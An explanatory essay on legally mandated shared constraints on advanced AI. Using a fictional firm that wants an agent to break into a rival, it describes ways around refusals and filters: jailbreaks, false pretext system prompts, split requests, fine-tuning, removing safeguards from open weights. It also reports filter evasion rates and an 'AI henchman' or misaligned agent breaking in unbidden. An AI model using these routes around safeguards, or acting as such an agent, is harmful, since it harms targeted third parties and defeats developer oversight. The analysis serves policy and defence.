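# Mandatory shared technical constraints on advanced AI systems

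## What the constraints are and who operates an AI system

A shared technical constraint on advanced AI is a limit on what an AI system will do, or can do, that the law requires every developer it covers to build in. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and first releases or deploys it. Such a constraint is roughly like the speed limiter that European law requires in heavy lorries. The manufacturer has to fit the limiter, but the owner may well not want it, and a competent mechanic can remove it.

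Two proposals come close to this idea. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that every civilian AI system in the world be bound by a set of negative rights. These rights protect people from interference, as the rights to life and property do, rather than entitling them to receive something, such as an education. An international convention would list the protected rights, and courts or a specialised agency would decide what counts as a breach. The operator would still choose the system's goal. For example, a household robot could have the goal of keeping the house clean, but it could not pursue that goal by getting rid of the inhabitants.

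O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) would instead take the limits from existing law. In *Law-Following AI*, they propose that the law require AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer work as well as a human expert, to refuse to act illegally even when the person they serve orders it. They care most about core criminal, constitutional and tort law. They are surest of the case for agents that exercise government power, and say they do not know when the requirement is justified elsewhere.

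Bajgar and Horenovsky also sketch how to set a penalty so that a limit outweighs a goal. Suppose that developers train a system by reward, that its task can earn at most R, that doing nothing earns zero, and that the designer will tolerate at most a probability q of violating a right. A penalty of R/q for each violation is then enough, because any plan with a risk above q carries an expected penalty larger than the most the task can earn. If q is one in a thousand, the penalty is a thousand times the largest reward. (Their paper divides by the probability of *respecting* the right, which would make the penalty far too small. The reasoning only works with the probability of a violation.) The weakness is that anyone who can retrain the system with a different reward can set the penalty to zero.

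### What a shared constraint is not

Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in most countries, and a firm that does it with an AI agent risks prosecution. But such a law doesn't make the agent any less able or willing to do it. Lawyers call rules that apply after the harm, like this one, ex post, and rules that apply beforehand ex ante. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an ex ante rule that would bar anyone from deploying an agent in a high-stakes role until it had reached a minimum score on a test of whether it follows the law. The two kinds of rule can coexist, as they do for driving, where the state licenses drivers and the courts still make them pay for crashes.

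A company's own usage policy also differs from a mandatory shared constraint, though the two can look very similar from outside. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes measures developers can take on their own initiative, such as filtering requests and outputs, checking who their customers are, and cutting off those who break the terms of service. A law on shared constraints might require exactly these measures, but the company would no longer decide whether to apply them. A company can relax its own policy or exempt itself or a favoured customer, and the policy does not bind its competitors.

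Another constraint is a duty to publish a safety plan. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such risk management was still voluntary when the report was written, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of these practices by law. If the duty is only to publish, a developer can comply with a plan that sets strict limits or hardly any.

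Regulation cannot require what is technically infeasible, as Bajgar and Horenovsky note in an essay for Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law. The requirements a law can sensibly impose therefore depend on how developers make a model.

### How developers train a model and teach it to refuse

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong, and nobody writes the model's knowledge down as rules.

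The first stage is pre-training. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, which takes weeks or months and, according to Bengio and colleagues, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, including about how intruders get into computers, and does not reliably refuse requests.

That tendency comes from post-training, much of which is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on new data. Developers can give the model examples to imitate, such as a request for help with a break-in paired with a reply that declines. They can also let the model produce its own answers to such requests, then reward those that decline and penalise those that comply. Enough of this training changes the model's weights so that it tends to decline similar requests that were never in the data.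 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this safety post-training.

Two features of the method affect anything an operator might later try. The refusal is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and programming skill, and more training can shift those weights back. The model may also decline to explain something it is still fully able to explain. Removing the dangerous ability would be better, but Shah and colleagues judged that this had "so far remained elusive technically".

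A model is also only one part of the product people use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some safeguards (the technical measures that carry out a constraint) are part of that surrounding software. A filter that blocks harmful requests, for example, can run alongside the model without being in its weights, so someone who builds their own system around the model can leave the filter out.

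### The ladder of access

An operator is whoever runs or directs an AI system and can configure or modify it. That may be a company, a state, an individual or the developer. A user only sends requests to a system that an operator has set up. How far anyone can get around a constraint depends on their level of access to the system.

Marlow makes industrial pumps and is bidding against a rival, Tessel, for a large contract. Marlow's managers want an AI agent to break into Tessel's computers and copy the price sheet. The model's developer has trained it to refuse such jobs.

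| Level of access | What Marlow can change | What stays out of Marlow's reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sending requests | The wording of each request and the story around it | Standing instructions, filters, weights, the developer's monitoring |
| 2. Writing the standing instructions | Also the text that the model receives before every request, and the tools it can use | The developer's filters, weights and monitoring |
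| 3. Using a fine-tuning service | Also the weights, indirectly, by supplying training examples | The weight files themselves, and the developer's filters and monitoring |
| 4. Holding the weights | The model and all the software around it | Nothing in that copy |
| 5. Training a model of its own | Everything, from the first training data onwards | Nothing; Marlow is now the developer |

At level 1, Marlow is technically a user. Its staff can lie about whose network it is, or split the job into pieces that each look harmless. Wording that gets past a refusal is called a jailbreak. Everything they type still passes through machines that the developer or its contractor controls, so the developer can look for signs of trouble and restrict an account that repeatedly triggers the monitors.

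Most businesses that build on someone else's model operate at Level 2. They reach the model through an API, an interface for programs, and write the standing instructions (usually called the system prompt) that shape its behaviour in every conversation. Marlow might write that the agent works for a security firm and that Tessel has hired it to test its defences. Genuine security testers would write much the same thing, which is a problem for a developer that wants to serve them. Marlow can also add scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan over many steps, keep notes and operate a computer. Neither the system prompt nor the scaffolding changes the model's weights.

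At level 3, Marlow uses a fine-tuning service. It sends in training examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and keeps the copy on its own servers. Marlow could send examples of an agent that accepts intrusion jobs. Fine-tuning makes Marlow a modifier, meaning an operator who changes a model that someone else made, although a statute may draw that line elsewhere. The developer can still inspect the examples before training and test the copy afterwards. This level of access also exists for some models whose weights are not public. *Beyond Release* (2025) listed GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as open to fine-tuning, along with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3, which have public weights.

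The largest step on the ladder is from level 3 to level 4. A developer who hosts a model can limit its use, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses these controls over that copy. The holder can retrain the model, remove its safeguards, build it into an agent and pass the result on without the developer knowing. Removing a safeguard sometimes takes very little work. Anderljung and Hazell report that deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A refusal that a model has learned in training can't be removed by deleting lines of code. A model's tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from it when one holds the weights.

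Marlow could get to level 4 by downloading an open-weight model, buying a copy under contract, or stealing one. It would also need hardware to run the model, which is a real obstacle for the largest models. The developer's own staff may be at this level from the start.

A pump maker that wants a leading model cannot afford Level 5, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that acquiring the resources to develop one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A large technology company or a state can pay that, and it then has no refusals to remove because it never has to train the model to refuse. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is a cheaper way to get part of the way there. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and the method can work even when the teacher's weights are secret.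 But it needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself take anyone past the best current models.

The levels are ordered by degree of control, not ease of access. A firm that meets a refusal at level 1 can go straight to level 4 without asking permission if a good enough open-weight model exists, whereas a fine-tuning service may ask who its customer is. The movement of misuse from constrained to unconstrained systems is known as displacement, and its likely extent is one of the harder things to estimate about mandatory shared constraints.

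Marlow's level on the ladder also affects whom a law has to address. O'Keefe and colleagues list four activities that could carry a legal duty: developing an agent, possessing one, deploying one and using one. A duty on developers alone restrains Marlow at levels 1 to 3, because the developer still runs the machines. At level 4, it restrains Marlow only as far as the built-in safeguards survive, and beyond that the law would need a duty on possession or use. At level 5, Marlow is itself the developer, so the duty restrains Marlow only if Marlow obeys it.

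### Operator misuse, user misuse and misalignment

If Marlow's managers order the break-in, that is operator misuse, which means the operator deliberately uses the system to cause serious harm. It is misalignment if the managers ask only for a competitive bid and the agent breaks into Tessel's network on its own, knowing that nobody at Marlow or the developer wants this. If Marlow uses the system to run an ordinary help desk on its website and a customer talks it into attacking Tessel, then an outside user has misused it, and Marlow has been careless at worst.

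The distinction matters because the operator doesn't always want the safeguards to work. With a misaligned agent or a malicious customer, Marlow and the developer want the same thing, and Marlow will willingly install a better monitor. When the managers themselves give the order, the safeguards are supposed to stop the same people who configure them. Good results against outside users are therefore weak evidence that safeguards will work against operators, and weaker still for operators who hold the weights.

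Some standard definitions of misuse and misalignment leave out harm that the developer itself orders. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user's intentional instruction to cause harm "against the intent of the developer", and misalignment as harm that the system knowingly causes against that same intent. This is a reasonable way for a developer to organise its own safety work. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse more broadly, as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and their examples include authoritarian governments that use AI for repressive surveillance. Their definition covers misuse by any operator, including the developer.

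Better alignment with the operator doesn't help either, because a more loyal agent is more useful to an operator who wants to commit a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to the person it serves and treats the law purely as a matter of risk and reward. They compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. A henchman working for Marlow would carry out the break-in unless the risk of getting caught outweighed the value of the price sheet.

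In practice, an order may be hard to distinguish from an accident. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who observe that people who delegate unethical work seldom ask for it outright. More often they name the result they want and ignore how it is achieved. A manager at Marlow might say "find out what Tessel is going to bid" and never ask how, and a prosecutor who had to prove intent would struggle. An agent with a working constraint would refuse to break in whatever the manager intended, because the constraint applies to the act. But the agent would have to distinguish Marlow's job from that of a tester whom Tessel really has hired, and the technical steps in the two jobs may be identical.

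## Why the constraints would be common and compulsory

Suppose one developer trains its model to refuse to help with Marlow's break-in and a rival does not. Marlow switches to the rival, the break-in goes ahead, and the careful developer loses a customer. The case for common, compulsory limits is that this problem is general. Safeguards cost money and drive customers away, which puts a developer that adopts them alone at a disadvantage. They also do little for safety when only one developer has them, because people who want to misuse AI move to whichever capable system restrains them least. Developers who are free to choose will therefore adopt too few safeguards, so the law should require the same ones of every developer.

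Safeguards can require more computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Customers also leave when safeguards get in their way. According to Anderljung and Hazell, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 once would not generate a picture of Joe Biden in a funny hat. Someone who only wanted the picture could have tried another product.

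The reasons for making a safeguard common differ from the reasons for making it compulsory. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year in computing and $15 million in lost customers, but saves it $12 million in lawsuits and bad publicity. A developer that adopts it alone loses $13 million. If every rival has to adopt it too, customers can't avoid the safeguard by switching, so the developer keeps them and comes out $2 million ahead. It might then lobby for the rule. But if the safeguard saves it only $5 million, the developer loses money even when everyone complies, and will cheat or drop out if it can. The rule may still be worth having, because most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the company, but it would have to be compulsory.

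### How much misuse a constraint removes

Suppose constrained systems refuse 1,000 would-be misusers, of whom 60% give up and 40% switch to an unconstrained model that is half as useful to them. (These numbers are illustrative.) The 400 who switch do half the harm they would have done, so 20% of the original harm remains. In general, the share of harm that remains is the share of misusers who switch multiplied by how useful the alternative is compared with the system that refused them.

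| Share who switch | Alternative 25% as useful | Alternative 50% as useful | Alternative 90% as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% of harm remains | 5% | 9% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 72% |

A developer acting alone prevents less harm than any case in this table, because its rivals' models are about as good as its own and switching takes a few minutes. If 90% of the people it refuses switch and lose nothing by it, 90% of the harm remains. A common rule helps because it leaves misusers with only the poor alternatives.

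The formula probably overstates how much constraints reduce harm. It assumes that the people who switch are average, when they are likely to be the most determined. If those 400 would have done 70% of the harm, 35% of it remains rather than 20%. The formula also assumes that the constrained systems refuse every misuser. If 200 of the 1,000 get through with a jailbreak and the other 800 behave as before, 36% remains. Harm isn't always proportional to a model's usefulness either. A model half as good at intrusion might never get into Tessel's network, or it might get in just as easily because Tessel's defences are poor.

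### What companies have done

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the competition argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

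Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving only models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If all its competitors at that level can already make such a case, it will delay until it matches them.

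The old promise was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the policy's second version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The original version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund think that the collective action problem is real and that being open about it is better than a promise nobody expects Anthropic to keep. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

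OpenAI has had a similar clause. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and OpenAI began rewriting the whole framework in August 2026. If several companies have clauses like this, one careless release gives each of them a reason to relax its requirements.

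The evidence supports the competition argument better for expensive measures than for refusals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of 12 companies. All 12 included safeguards on deployed models, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anthropic likewise keeps its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, but it won't commit on its own to halting, or to building security that could keep a state from stealing its weights. So most large developers already accept some limits on what their models will do for customers. For those limits, the better argument for compulsion is that a single capable developer without them can serve everyone the others turn away.

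Companies have also slowed down without any law. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it might pause in other situations too, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says that it would "strongly consider pausing" in them. By November it had delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks. OpenAI paused some of its own work in September. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI describes caution as a real competitive disadvantage and asks for shared standards to remove it.

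These episodes show that a company will accept some disadvantage alone, though perhaps not much. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. The company would accept a wait at least four times as long if its rivals had to wait too, which roughly fits the competition argument. However, the 14-day wait may be short simply because it is a trial.

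A voluntary agreement among developers to limit their systems might be illegal, and even if it were lawful, any company could leave it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on a joint safety framework in September 2026. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reported lawyers' warnings that such coordination could break American competition law because it might count as an agreement to restrict output. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption, while OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary. Amodei argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary pledges is enough to endanger the public. A statute would at least make that retreat illegal.

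The companies that make this argument also stand to gain from it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, says that the leading companies' calls for strict safety could protect their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. His suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good reason not to let those companies draft the law. But it doesn't show that misusers would stay with constrained developers when they could switch to unconstrained ones. Anthropic itself recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, but if a small developer has a capable model and no duty to constrain it, misusers will go there.

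### Displacement abroad and the value of delay

A national law has little effect on a model trained abroad, or on one whose weights people have already downloaded, so the collective action problem that Anthropic describes among companies reappears among countries. This is the most serious objection to mandatory shared constraints, because Marlow may find a foreign or open-weight model that doesn't refuse break-ins, or whose refusals it can remove. The objection often gets confused with Donald Trump's argument that slowing AI development would let China get ahead. His argument is a reason against long pauses, and Amodei partly shares it. He opposes stopping development altogether because, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him, authoritarian states must not build AI first. But a developer can teach a model to refuse break-ins and still train the next one.

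How much trouble those models cause depends on how far they lag behind the constrained ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei's November essay put American developers rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is one executive's estimate, second-hand, and he uses the American lead to argue for tighter export controls. It also covers Chinese models in general, and the best open-weight models could lag by more or less. A model's lag at a particular task, such as intrusion, may also differ from its general lag.

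Some kinds of misuse involve no lag, because they don't require a leading model. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it produced a list of over 40,000 toxins in a few hours, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software. A law aimed at developers of the most advanced general models would not have covered it.

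Where there is a lag, the usual reply is that delay is useful even if unconstrained models eventually catch up. The earlier example gives a rough sense of the benefit. Suppose a new capability would cause 100 units of harm a month without constraints and 20 with them. A lag of three months then avoids 240 units, six months avoids 480, and 12 months avoids 960. After the lag, an unconstrained model of equal quality is available. If 60% of misusers still don't make the effort to switch, the constraint continues to avoid 60 units a month. If everyone has switched, it avoids no further harm from that capability. But each new generation of constrained models begins a new lag, so as long as lags persist, the unconstrained models available to misusers are always several months out of date.

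A delay of a few months is worth more if defenders use it. Anderljung and Hazell note that the skill that finds a weakness in software can also help repair it. If Tessel and similar firms could use the constrained model to fix their weaknesses first, and this halved the damage from each later attack, the benefit would continue after the unconstrained model arrived. If they did nothing, the same attacks would come six months later. Software firms can often repair a flaw within weeks. Getting every chemical supplier to screen its orders for ingredients of novel toxins would probably take years, and a delay of a few months would cover only a small part of that time.

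Rivals can shorten the lag by distillation. Amodei wants stronger measures against this and tighter controls on chip exports. If a country constrains its own developers but lets others copy their models cheaply, the lag will shrink.

### The cost to legitimate users

Most people who ask an AI system about network security do not intend to commit a crime. Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones, a problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios.

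The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. This equals the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average value of a legitimate use. The targetedness ratio measures how well the restriction separates misuse from legitimate use. It is the percentage of misuses caught divided by the percentage of legitimate uses caught, multiplied by the average effect on a misuse divided by the average effect on a legitimate use. (The paper's verbal definition of targetedness gives the inverse of this ratio, but the formula is the version that works.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a restriction does more good than damage if the product exceeds 1.

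Suppose one request in 10,000 is a misuse, and a misuse does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The model's total harm is then about 0.05 times its total good. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of misuses and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. If blocking a request removes all of its harm or value, the filter prevents about 4.5 times as much harm as the good it blocks (90 × 0.05), so it is worth having. It still looks terrible to customers, because out of a million requests it stops 90 misuses and blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones.

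A filter prevents less harm when blocked misusers can go elsewhere. Under a common rule that leaves 20% of the harm, each block prevents only 80% of a misuse, and the product falls to 3.6. If one developer installs the same filter alone and 90% of the harm moves elsewhere, the product is 0.45, and the filter does more harm than good. This assumes that honest customers put up with the refusals. If they switch as readily as the misusers do, society loses less and the ratio recovers, but the developer loses their business, which is why it was reluctant to install the filter.

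Anderljung and Hazell think that restrictions on a capability are more likely to be justified when later measures, such as defences and punishment, don't work well enough. They also think the case is stronger when the harms are large, either relative to the benefits or in absolute terms, and when the restriction barely affects legitimate use. An app built to undress people in photographs does so much harm for so little benefit that nothing worthwhile would be lost by blocking it entirely. Drug discovery is a harder case because both the benefits and the possible harm are large. They suggest blocking very toxic results by default, with an approval process for researchers who need them to develop countermeasures.

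Developers can often improve targeting by looking at a customer's behaviour over many requests instead of judging each one alone. Anderljung and Hazell add that such checks often work best when their details stay secret, as speed cameras do. Secrecy is awkward for a compulsory rule, since developers have to know what the law requires. A law could specify the required result and leave the detection methods confidential. Developers could then also use different filters, so a trick that defeats one wouldn't automatically defeat them all.

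By these criteria, the theft of Tessel's price sheet is a weak case for a compulsory limit. The damage is one lost contract, computer intrusion is already a crime, and a blanket refusal would also block security testers whose work looks the same. The case is much stronger if the target is a hospital or a power grid, because prosecuting the attacker afterwards would do little to help the people harmed.

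## Constraints on models that the developer hosts

Suppose Marlow's managers ask a hosted model to copy Tessel's price sheet, falsely claiming that Tessel has hired them to test its defences. The request has to get past several layers of safeguards before they see an answer.

### One request, step by step

As a first check, the developer may ask Marlow for a company registration number or a passport before opening an account. This identifies Marlow but doesn't reveal what the managers are planning. An outsider can also steal an honest customer's login, so developers tend to demand stronger account security from customers who face fewer restrictions.

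Next, an input filter checks the request. It is often a second, smaller language model that the developer has trained to recognise forbidden material. The request includes the cover story, but the filter cannot check with Tessel whether that story is true. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that such filters can also miss a job that someone has split up or spread over several accounts.

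If the request gets through, the model may refuse it because of its safety training. The model processes the whole conversation and may interpret the context better than a small filter would. But jailbreaks can still get past this training. Developers can train the model against each new jailbreak, though this sometimes makes it refuse ordinary medical questions.

An output filter then checks the reply as the model writes it, and can stop it halfway. It catches harmful answers to questions that looked innocent, but it can miss an answer that the model has disguised at the user's request. Newer filters therefore check the reply together with the request. Another kind of filter, called a probe, checks the model's internal calculations instead of its words. If the model is working as an agent, filters have to act quickly, because Marlow's software may carry out each command within seconds.

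A hosted model can also pass a query to a weaker model instead of refusing it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does this for some topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, by handing queries to Claude Opus 4.8. Marlow might therefore still get some help.

Finally, the developer can monitor the account over time. Forty questions about Tessel's login page in a week would look odd, even though one means little. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than software can, but they are slow and have to read customers' data. The developer can then end the session, suspend the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. All this requires keeping records, which some customers have negotiated to prevent. Marlow may also get the price sheet before the developer suspends the account.

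### How well the filters work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the filters with the most detailed published results. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The published tests mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The first generation of filters stopped most attacks but was expensive to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against a guarded one, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured the effect on honest users in 5,000 real conversations, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running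 the model.

The second generation saves money by checking most traffic with only a probe. The probe takes numbers the model has already computed while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange looks. It smooths the score over neighbouring words so that one odd word doesn't cause the system to flag a whole reply. For a mid-sized open model, the probe takes roughly 20,000 times less computation per word than a small separate filter. If the score is high, a separate filter reads both sides of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to this second stage.

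Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They asked testers to find a single method that would make the guarded model answer eight forbidden questions. An automated grader compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have written. A method counted as a high-risk flaw if its answers to more than five of the questions scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's.

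| Design | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Computing cost, oldest design = 100 | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design looks best, and nobody in about 1,700 hours of testing found a method that worked on all eight questions. But one flaw in 198,000 queries is weak evidence that it improves on the oldest design. At the oldest design's rate, that many queries would produce between three and four flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together provide better evidence that reading both sides of a conversation helps. They had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest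 design's rate.

The effort needed to find a flaw, here 30 hours, is more informative than the rate of one flaw in 198,000 queries. Testers send thousands of failed attempts while they develop a method but can reuse it once they have it, so the rate doesn't show what share of harmful requests the filter blocks. More skilled testers, working outside the paid programme with automated tools, did find a universal jailbreak for the third design, meaning one that works on most or all of the forbidden questions.

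Even a successful jailbreak can make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that had beaten the older filters. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that a better jailbreak could reduce performance less.

The filters now have little effect on ordinary users. When Anthropic ran the last design in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, it would have refused 0.05% of real queries. Anthropic estimates that the design would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original filters, but the oldest design in the newer tests already refused only 0.073% of queries, so most of that drop didn't come from the last design.

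A refusal rate this low greatly improves the earlier ratio of harm prevented to good blocked. If the filter in that example wrongly blocked 0.05% of legitimate requests instead of 1%, the ratio would rise from 4.5 to 90. But the filter covers subjects most customers never raise, so a working chemist would presumably be refused far more often than the average customer. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate filters did.

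### What outside testers find

Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, but outside testers also report large improvements. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes two models released six months apart. The second took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for some kinds of request. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested, and in February 2026 its researchers announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

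The protection is also narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, put the time to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Models therefore don't become much safer just by becoming more capable, and a developer has to spend money on safeguards, an expense that competition discourages.

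Developers clearly spend different amounts on safeguards, or get different results from what they spend. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. An attacker who can switch models only has to pay the lowest of these costs.

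A developer that hosts its model can at least repair it. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses*, a trade press report, says researchers at Amazon jailbroke Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that American export controls then led to a temporary worldwide shutdown. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated filter that it said stopped that method more than 99% of the time.

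### Letting vetted operators through

Filters work less well for computer intrusion because legitimate security work looks so similar. Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest cyber model through Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release. Developers have responded by giving more freedom to customers they have checked. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them.

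OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added higher levels. Anthropic has a similar scheme with three tiers. The table shows OpenAI's levels as of May 2026 and Anthropic's tiers from late 2026. The sources are OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

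| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | General users | General work, with standard safeguards |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Finding flaws, analysing malware, checking repairs |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5-Cyber | A limited group that protects critical infrastructure | Authorised break-in tests |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
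| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids |

GPT-5.5-Cyber differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, and OpenAI says it is not meant to be much more capable. In one published example, a customer asks for a working demonstration of a known software flaw. The ordinary model refuses, but the version with trusted access writes it. When the customer then asks to try it on a live computer, only GPT-5.5-Cyber does so. The request names the target but includes no evidence that the owner has agreed, so safety at that level depends heavily on whether OpenAI chose the right customer.

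The developer mostly decides who gets access. Marlow could apply for Anthropic's lowest tier by proving its identity, describing its security work and declaring that it has certain protections on its accounts. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier requires more evidence. For example, a testing firm could provide a professional accreditation, and a company's own team could provide proof of a security programme. The US government helps review every application for the top tier.

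Anthropic also considers whether someone might divert the capability or force a customer to share its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

These checks establish who an applicant is and what work it does, but not whether each later job is legitimate. Anthropic requires a company's own testing team to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves every test in advance, but a dishonest team could lie. An accredited firm could also accept payment from Marlow to attack Tessel. The vetting would still leave a record of who had access, which might deter some firms.

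Some limits remain after vetting. OpenAI still blocks verified defenders from stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other acts in every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. To detect violations, it normally requires customers to let it keep their data and have people review suspicious activity. Organisations already exempt from data retention can stay exempt for their own internal work, which makes any misuse by them harder to detect.

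Withdrawing a vetted firm's access doesn't undo earlier misuse. The firm keeps any attack tool it has already written with the model, and it can apply to another developer for access. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for a scheme aimed at vetted businesses and security practitioners, that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

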